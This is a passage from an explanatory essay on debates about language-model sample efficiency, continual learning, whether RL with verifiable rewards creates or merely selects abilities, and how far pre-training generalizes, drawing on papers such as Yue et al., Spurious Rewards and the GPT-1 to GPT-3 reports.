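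Larger models learn more from each token, so size might seem to offer a way out. Patel rules this out with a standard formula for pre-training loss:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. If a developer splits a fixed amount of computing power between N and D to minimize loss, the second term is β/α times the third. An infinitely large model would have no second term, so it could reach the same loss with a third term 1 + β/α times as large. It would therefore need less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the constants from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10, so making today's kind of model bigger can't close a 50,000-fold gap.

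These figures cover all of training, but Amodei's claim is about how fast a model learns afterwards. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly argues that people don't learn to drive from thirty hours of practice alone, because they start with about two decades of prior learning. Patel replies that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while a trained model does. That is the right comparison, but he cites no measurement, and a model might need only the language's manual in its context.

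He also concedes that the inefficiency may not matter much commercially, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A reader who commented on Patel's December essay went further and argued that tens of thousands of copies could collect data, build environments and retrain the model. Together they could learn a job faster than a person does, even if they needed a thousand times the data. The reader made an exception for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to learn from a thousand separate wars.

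### Sutton's objection

In February, Patel put an argument about Excel and PowerPoint to Amodei as a paraphrase of Sutton, though he said he wasn't sure Sutton held that view. Sutton's own argument to Patel was more radical. He argued that a language model learns what a person did in a given situation, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Text prediction provides no goal that would define the right thing to say, and a deployed model's weights don't change when events turn out differently from what it wrote.

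Patel objected that RL does give models a goal, such as solving an olympiad problem. Sutton answered that maths involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the world from experience. His answer is less convincing for agents that already train by acting in a web shop or a simulated household, where the environment responds to what they do.

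Sutton's case for learning on the job rests on what he calls the big world hypothesis. Nobody can teach a model everything in advance, because each job has its own people, with preferences that differ from the average. Amodei can accept this and say that the context window will hold such details. Sutton expects them to go into the weights, but his hypothesis implies only that a model must keep learning, not where it should store what it learns.

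Sutton also denies that current training methods promote good generalization. He says gradient descent finds a solution to the training problems, and when that solution works on other problems, it's because researchers kept adjusting things until it did. As evidence, he points out that new training often damages old abilities. If he is right, updating a deployed model's weights is risky too. This is a bigger problem for Patel, who wants to build on language models, than for Sutton, who wants to replace them. Xi and colleagues found little forgetting across five environments, which is mildly reassuring for Patel's plan.

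### Getting experience into the weights

Patel estimates that 30–50% of a developer's computing power goes to serving users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. Only deployment exposes a model to customers' real tasks, the way their organizations work and its own typical mistakes. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. He argues that saved notes are not enough, just as a beginner couldn't learn the saxophone from written advice left by students who had each tried it once. The analogy works for skills, but notes work well for facts, such as the setting that makes a company's tests run.

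Some companies train on deployment data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its Tab model using more than 400 million requests a day. All these requests train the model for the same objective, predicting which edits programmers will accept. This method couldn't learn one customer's habits, because a single customer would supply far too few examples.

Patel's preferred remedy is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the session in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without the session acts as the student. The student attempts a task, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards the teacher's. If the teacher gives the obscure test setting a probability of 90% and the student gives it 1%, training raises the student's probability until the model can produce the setting without the session in its context. This needs no verifiable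 reward, and it provides a signal at every token instead of one score per attempt.

But the student can only acquire what the teacher learned, so Patel's remedy depends on in-context learning as much as Amodei's view does. Patel and Amodei disagree about whether what the model learns can stay in the context. Patel thinks it can't, partly because long contexts take up a lot of memory.

His more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is meant for tasks that nobody can repeat. A model would build a simulation of its job and practise in it, much as the game-playing system EfficientZero plays dozens of imagined games for each step of a real one. That would make the task repeatable, but the model would also learn the simulation's mistakes, and a business is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

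Patel still considers today's RL on language models essential, because it produces agents competent enough to start gaining experience. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up and distil what it learned into its weights. In December he had expected early versions of continual learning within a year, but thought that reaching a human level might take another five to ten.

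## The view that RL mainly selects from what pre-training supplied

Amodei and Patel both expect RL to make models much more competent. On a third view, most of that competence is already in the base model, and RL only makes the model show it more often. If this is right, further RL will run out of abilities to bring out, and new ones will have to come from another source. The case for this view consists of two theoretical arguments and experiments, mostly on RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

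### What the best penalized policy looks like

The first argument starts from the fact that RL can reward only the attempts that a model makes. It has an exact version for RL with a penalty for drifting away from the base model, π₀. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of moving. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximizes this objective:

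$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result for verifiable rewards. Both papers interpret this result as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the base model gives the right answer 2% of the time, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and exp(1/β) = 100 (so β is about 0.22). The right answer's weight becomes 0.02 × 100 = 2, while the wrong answers keep their weight of 0.98. Dividing by the total of 2.98 gives the right answer a probability of about 67%. Other starting points give:

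| Chance of the right answer in the base model | Chance in the best penalized policy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0 |

The formula also preserves the proportions among right answers. If the model reached the answer by algebra 1.5% of the time and by geometry 0.5% of the time, algebra stays three times as common as geometry.

This result describes few real training runs, because many have no such penalty and others have a very weak one. Yue and colleagues removed the penalty from their main runs and tried a coefficient of 0.001 in a side experiment. With β = 0.001, the formula gives a multiplier of e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so a multiplier that large would make almost any right answer near certain. In that case, sampling limits RL, because training will never come across an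 answer that the model gives once in a trillion attempts.

The formula also treats every answer as separate, although all of them depend on the same weights. If rewards on some problems teach a model to check its arithmetic, checked solutions become more likely on problems where it had never produced one. Even a failed attempt can help, because probabilities add up to 1, and making the failure less likely makes something else more likely, possibly an answer that training has never sampled.

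*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt about long chains of reasoning. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 15-step problem about once in 33,000 attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the long one 46% of the time. It has learned no new steps, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. Whether this counts as selection depends partly on how the term is defined.

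### How much a pass or a fail can teach

The second argument is about quantities of information. One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per attempt. This is 1 bit at a 50% success rate, about 0.08 bits at 1%, and about 0.0015 bits at 0.01%. When nearly every attempt fails, one more failure is no surprise and teaches almost nothing.

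Text prediction provides a signal at every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the maximum information per token at 16 bits early in pre-training and about 3 bits for most of it. At 3 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of text carry 30,000 bits, while a pass/fail reward on an attempt of that length carries at most one bit. The argument is that RL can hardly be teaching the model anything substantial with so little information, so it must be selecting among things the model already knows.

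But the number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. Learning which of two habits leads to right answers takes one bit, and it could change the result on thousands of problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million attempts, so the pass/fail verdicts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. That was enough to raise its success rate on the maths contest fivefold.

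A blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), explains this by what the bits are about. Most of the signal in text prediction concerns tokens that hardly affect whether a task succeeds, whereas the whole of the reward concerns success. If quantity were decisive, SFT on a model's own successful attempts should beat RL, since it gets a signal at every token of the same kind of text. According to the post, it does worse in practice. (The post cites no experiment for this and describes itself as speculative.)

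The post accepts a weaker version of the argument, in which RL can handle tasks a few bits away from what the base model does but couldn't teach a language from scratch, and needs a starting success rate well above zero. This is more plausible than the full claim, because RL can need a good starting point and still go beyond it.

### Base models that overtake their RL-trained versions

Yue and colleagues made this view prominent with an experiment that tested Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on three kinds of task before and after RL.

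| Task | Models before RL | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Maths with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the maths comparisons start from true base models. The programming and image comparisons start from models that had already been trained further, because RL straight from a base model tends to be unstable on those tasks. For most comparisons, the team used RL-trained models that other groups had released. In maths, they measured pass@k up to k = 128 on the larger test sets and up to k = 1,024 on the two small contest sets.

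The RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one RL-trained model led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but lost that lead as k rose. Results on programming and image problems followed the same pattern.

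The lists of solved problems also support this view. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

Yue's team then tested whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Under the base model, the RL-trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical solutions. This is weaker evidence than the problem lists, because the test used only two problems and an average can hide a crucial step that the base model was very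 unlikely to produce. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single step with a one-in-a-million chance raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, rather than with RL, had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k. Training on a stronger model's text can evidently widen the range of problems a small model can solve, so the small model's size wasn't what limited RL.

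The team also did their own RL on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, with 2,000 competition problems. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in per cent:

| | Training problems | New problems from the same collection | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

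From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 on new problems rose by 3 points, while pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. On MATH500, however, models trained with all six RL algorithms tested scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These small leads matter little because the base model already scored 96.2%, which left little room for improvement. But they do contradict the paper's summary that base models do better on every benchmark once k is large.

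The theory of the penalized optimum predicts selection, but it can't explain this narrowing. Under the formula, the chance of success rises on every training problem that the base model sometimes solves, so pass@k should rise at every k. In the real runs, pass@256 fell even on the training problems. When Yue and colleagues added their small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 dropped much further, though staying closer to the base model might be expected to preserve more of its range. The cause must lie in how training reaches its final policy. Sampling 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 helped somewhat, as did making the trained model's output more random, but neither closed the gap with the base model.

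### Whether pass@k measures ability

The first reply to these results is that base models make lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* examines a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The base model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among those 30 answers would find the right one within 128 attempts 99% of the time. Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing would score 64% with 1,024 attempts per problem.

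Yue's team had anticipated this. They asked a model for AIME answers without reasoning, removed the problems it occasionally got right that way, and found a similar pattern on the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for four of six. Their best defence is probably the programming result, because lucky guesses are rare in programming.

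Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. They counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were sound, and had an 8-billion-weight model judge each solution several times. On the usual measure, which counts only the answer, the 32-billion-weight base model caught up with its RL-trained version, as before. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is better evidence because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended.

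The effect was much less visible on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. The results also call for caution because the judge was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and may favor solutions written in the style of an RL-trained model. Wen and colleagues checked some of its judgments by hand, but only on a selection of hard problems.

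They also prove that rewarding a model only for correct answers makes sound reasoning more common on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Supporters of the selection view can accept this, because the model still has to produce some sound reasoning before RL can favour it.

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems, the results for a 7-billion-weight model were:

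| | Before RL | After RL with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least 20% of attempts | 14.9% of problems | 22.7% |
| Solved in at least 80% of attempts | 1.1% of problems | 12.0% |

By this standard, RL greatly extends what the model can do. *Beyond Pass@k* shows that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all τ, and that the weight shifts towards very low success rates as k grows. So the two measures describe the same results but give different weight to rare successes.

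Whether RL creates new abilities depends on what counts as an ability, which experiments can't settle. If solving a problem once in a thousand attempts is enough, the base model already has most of the RL-trained model's abilities. If ability requires solving it most of the time, RL creates an ability whenever it raises a success rate from 5% to 90%, and the selection view is false by definition. Reliability matters to a user who needs one dependable answer, but rare successes matter more for forecasting how far RL can go, because RL needs successes to reinforce. That is a reason to keep using pass@k for such forecasts, with guesses filtered out.

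### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments on this narrowing have had mixed results. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and finds the losses at the edge of its competence, on problems it solves only once in many attempts. These losses occur when training commits the model to one way of answering and it stops producing the alternatives.

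Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no narrowing when they followed OLMo-2-1B, a very small, openly documented model with a billion weights, through 13 checkpoints of RL. On grade-school maths problems, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret this as selection, because the base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 256 attempts.

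They also planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, so RL hadn't given the model a noticeably clearer representation of errors. But pass@1 had risen by only 3 points, so there wasn't much change to find. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL did bring out correct moves that had been almost absent on hard puzzles, even though pass@16 barely changed.

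*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct rebuttal. Suppose training samples eight attempts at a problem and one succeeds. If the true success rate is anywhere near one in eight, pass@256 is already practically 100%, and further training on that problem can't raise it. Further training can still make the model's answers more alike, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. Most updates in ordinary RL are on problems like this, so we should expect pass@256 to fall even if the model is also learning to solve new problems.

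In the last three quarters of an RL run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The extra training barely improved the model's accuracy on a single attempt and reduced the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, although a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. This is hard to interpret, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so luck alone will make some problems seem to become solvable.

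A second experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Such a group contains no success to select, and GRPO would produce no update from it. Here each failure earned −1, and if training doesn't subtract the group's average, eight failures still push the model away from what it just tried. The base model may still have given the new solutions extremely rarely, so the result doesn't prove that RL created them, but it does show that RL doesn't have to cause the narrowing.

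### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mainly brings out what pre-training supplied, it might work even when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 points from rewarding only the format.

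"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" attributes the gains to a habit from pre-training. Before RL, the model wrote code as part of its reasoning on 65% of problems, without running it, and this rose to over 90% with spurious rewards. Random rewards should push each habit up and down equally often, but GRPO limits how far an update can push a token's probability, often to within 20% of its old value. A token at 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, while a token at 90% can't reach its limit of 108%. Upward pushes are therefore cut off for rare tokens but not for common ones, which makes common habits slightly stronger. Accuracy improves if those habits are useful.

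The same rewards often did not help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which lacked a useful habit of this kind. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that some of these models got worse and that even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

The test problems may have been in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to figures in *Checking the Checkers*. On a set of uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have found the layers through which spurious RL switches Qwen from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. But it counted every question that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of its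 conclusion.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account. Its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, though stray copies could still be elsewhere in the data. It concludes that random rewards combined with GRPO's limit mostly change how varied the model's output is. That change alone could raise pass@1 if the model's most common answer is usually right. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies use different prompts, limits and models.

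The size of the effect is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with official or standardized results and found many of them too low. For *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the paper gives a reported starting score of 49.4% and a comparison score of 64.3%. Measured from the higher score, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards to about 14. The comparison is imperfect because some of the higher scores came from prompts with worked examples. But the original team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raises the model's score before RL by 19.4 points over the default prompt, so much of the gain from random rewards was evidently available without any RL.

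*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later separated the effect of the reward from that of the prompt. It trained a version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. Final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Neither the reward nor the string contained any mathematics, so the models must already have had whatever the instruction brought out.

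These results support the selection view for one model family on one kind of test, but they don't show that correct rewards work the same way. Correct rewards added nearly 8 points more than random ones in the original experiment, and random rewards fail on most of the models and newer problems where researchers have tried them. Later studies can easily control for the effect of random rewards by running the same RL with random rewards and a well-chosen prompt, then crediting the correct reward only with what it adds.

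## How far pre-training generalizes

The selection view and Amodei's case for varied RL tasks both depend on how far pre-training generalizes. Amodei told Patel that generalization came from training on varied text. The papers on GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly support this, but the models also grew much larger as their text became more varied.

### From books to the web

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* introduced GPT-1, which OpenAI trained in 2018 on over 7,000 unpublished books from genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model separately for each task. The tasks drew on school exams, image captions and government reports, which have little in common with fantasy novels. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets.

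The team trained the same network from random weights on eight of the tasks to measure how much pre-training on books had helped. Without pre-training, the average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Pre-training raised the score from 30.9 to 82.0 on rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, but only from 53.8 to 56.0 on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Training on the narrow text did produce transfer when GPT-1 also got labelled examples of each task, usually thousands of them, and it produced a little even without labelled examples. For example, to judge whether a sentence was favourable, the researchers added "very" to the end and checked whether the model then gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Scores on tests like this rose steadily during pre-training. Amodei was recalling a different measure, how well the model predicted other kinds of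 text, which the paper doesn't report.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced GPT-2, which they trained on about 8 million documents collected from 45 million links that met a minimum rating on Reddit. They tested reading comprehension without fine-tuning by putting a document and some questions in the context window and letting the model continue the text. It scored 55 on a test where people score 89, matching or beating three of four systems that had trained on the test's own 127,000 examples. But its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from each article, and it correctly answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions.

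The paper attributes these skills to demonstrations that occur naturally in web text. A news story may quote a politician's post in French and then give the English, so a model that predicts such stories well has to learn some translation. The team had filtered out non-English pages, which left only about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 out of 100 in French-to-English translation on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5, but such research commonly used about 500 times as much French.

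GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights, trained on a still wider mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues typically gave it 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in its context window, without changing its weights. It got 71.2% right on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could look up documents. On a harder set of questions, GPT-3 got 29.9% right and the fine-tuned system got 44.5%.

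### Separating breadth from size

The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, so a comparison between the two can't show what the web text contributed. But Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of model on the same text, and they describe the smallest, with 117 million weights, as equivalent to GPT-1. None of the GPT-2 models had any training on the tests below. (For perplexity, lower is better.)

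| Test | Best earlier system | Smallest GPT-2 | Largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing common noun in a children's book | 85.7% | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 59.2% | 46.0% | 63.2% |
| Wikipedia articles, small training set (perplexity) | 39.1 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| Wikipedia articles, large training set (perplexity) | 18.3 | 37.5 | 17.5 |

On the ten measures in the paper's main results, the smallest model beat the best earlier system on four and the largest on nine. Training on varied text therefore gave a model of GPT-1's size some ability to predict unfamiliar kinds of writing, especially where specialized systems had little data to learn from. It didn't give the small model much factual knowledge. On the factual questions, the smallest GPT-2 scored no higher than the 1.0% achieved by a trivial program that gives the most common answer for each type of question,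 such as "who" or "where".

The Wikipedia results are the paper's best evidence for transfer from one source of text to another. GPT-2's training text excluded all Wikipedia documents, yet the largest GPT-2 predicted Wikipedia articles slightly better than systems trained on them. Copied passages probably don't explain this, because only 2.4% of the eight-word sequences in the larger Wikipedia test also occurred in GPT-2's training text, compared with 9.1% in that test's own training set. The smallest GPT-2, trained on the same web pages, did far worse.

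None of this evidence isolates the effect of breadth. To do that, researchers would have to train the same network on equal amounts of fiction and web text, then give both versions the same tests. Comparing GPT-1 with the smallest GPT-2 comes close, but the papers don't report the same tests for both without fine-tuning. GPT-2 also had more training text, with nearly 7 billion words (40 gigabytes at about six bytes a word) against roughly 1 billion in GPT-1's books.

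The effect of size is easier to see in GPT-3, because Brown and colleagues trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each from the same mixture. The smallest was again about as big as GPT-1.

| Test | 125 million weights | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no examples | 4.2% | 41.8% | 64.3% |
| TriviaQA, 64 examples | 7.0% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 42.7% | 72.5% | 76.2% |
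| LAMBADA, 15 examples | 22.0% | 81.3% | 86.4% |

Adding examples to the context window cut the smallest model's LAMBADA score almost in half but raised the largest model's score by 10 points. All eight models were trained on the same varied text, so variety alone doesn't produce a model that learns well from examples.

This is consistent with Amodei's view, since his list of ingredients includes scale as well as breadth, but it changes the lesson for RL. If varied text helped mainly in large models, the same may be true of varied environments, and experiments on small models could underestimate how much they help large ones.

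A less welcome possibility for Amodei is that broad training text helps mostly by covering more of the subjects that models are tested on. Liu and colleagues' mid-training experiments suggest this, because adding code or mathematics mostly improved prediction of code or mathematics. If coverage explains most of the gain from GPT-1 to GPT-2, developers will have to build RL environments for nearly every kind of work they want a model to do. The French result suggests that coverage doesn't explain everything, because very little French was enough to produce some translation, although the training text did contain real examples of the task.

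### Common and rare material

GPT-2 translated into English better than into French. It scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English but only 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically compiled dictionary. Its training data contained an enormous amount of English and very little French, so it could produce fluent English even when it interpreted the French poorly, but it had few examples to draw on when writing French.

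Arithmetic shows a similar pattern. Given worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered all the two-digit additions it was tested on, 80.2% of those with three digits, about 25% with four and under 10% with five. Long sums are rarer than short ones in ordinary text, but they also take more steps, so these scores can't show which of the two causes the drop in accuracy.

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested models whose training text was public and counted how often each number appeared in that text. On some arithmetic tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages written in a simple cipher. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely string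 of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The decoding steps are the same in both cases, so a model that only carried them out would do equally well on both.

RL on reasoning seems to reduce this problem without removing it. In 2024, McCoy's team repeated their tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with RL to reason before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, but it was still worse on unlikely text and rare tasks than on likely text and common ones.

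According to Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, researchers studying brittle reasoning commonly find that a model's performance depends on how often similar problems occur in its training data. Models could show this dependence and still do more than look up answers, since a person who has practised a procedure mostly on familiar numbers also makes more mistakes with unfamiliar ones. But a high average score on a subject can hide very low scores on its rarer problems, and anyone who judges a model by the average will expect too much of it on those problems.

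### Facts that work in one direction

A second kind of unevenness follows from the training objective. A sentence that names Tom Cruise and then his mother trains a model to predict her name after his, but doesn't directly train it to predict his name after hers. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) called the resulting failure "the reversal curse". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

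The gap could simply be another effect of frequency, since far more web pages are about Tom Cruise than about his mother. The team's other experiment avoids this problem by using invented people. The researchers fine-tuned models on sentences that always gave a person's name and description in the same order. When they gave the description and asked for the name, models that had seen only the name before the description were no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one.

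The failure concerns facts stored in the weights. A capable model can easily answer in either direction if the sentence is in its context window. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with matched data in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They found that models could generalize more flexibly, including to reversals, from facts in the context than from fine-tuning on the same facts. Patel's plan to move what a model learns on the job from its context into its weights may therefore lose some of this flexibility.

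Newer models may do better on the original celebrity questions without having overcome the problem. A model that reasons before answering could run through famous people whose parents it can name until one fits. This would not help with an obscure fact for which the model has no candidates to try.

### Tracing answers back to documents

Ruis and colleagues asked which training documents a model relies on when it answers a question. The direct way to find out would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how much less likely its answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. The researchers instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the model as it stands:

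$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

Here x is a document, L is the model's loss on it and f is the log-probability of the model's answer. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights. A document gets a high score if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. The full H is too large to calculate for a model with billions of weights, so the team used an approximation that covers only some of the layers. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

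They then scored 5 million pre-training documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions, which covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

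| Answer appears in the top 500 documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Maths questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents containing the answer to one of the steps, but these documents hadn't ranked in the top 500. Material on how to solve the problem ranked highly instead. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included at least one that explained how to calculate a slope or gave code for doing so. One was a short JavaScript function that worked out the equation of a line. Code was also much more common near the top than in the sample as a whole, as were posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

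A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with other slope questions that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did most maths questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. This is good evidence that the models had learned a procedure. There was also some real transfer between formats, since a JavaScript function influenced an answer written in words.

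The same results show that this transfer was narrow. A document's influence on slope questions generally didn't predict its influence on questions of a different type, such as linear equations. The models reused a method on new numbers, which is a much weaker form of generalization than applying what they had learned in one branch of maths to another. Ruis and colleagues suggest that some data, such as code, may help with many tasks at once, but their experiment doesn't establish this.

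The main objection is that 2.5 billion tokens are a small sample of the training text. The models might rely on rare documents that contain the exact answers and that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents that ranked highly were plainly relevant and it would be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their argument is convincing for easy arithmetic, but much less so for a contest problem whose full solution may appear on only a few web pages. The study also left out the fine-tuning data, although the models that wrote the answers had been through SFT.

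Researchers can also train a model on a known procedure and test which skills it gains. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) pre-trains models on sequences generated by simple algorithms, which contain no facts about the world to memorize. This training significantly improved particular reasoning skills, and again the gains depended on which procedure was used. The result supports the idea that models can acquire reusable procedures.

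### Tests that may be in the training text

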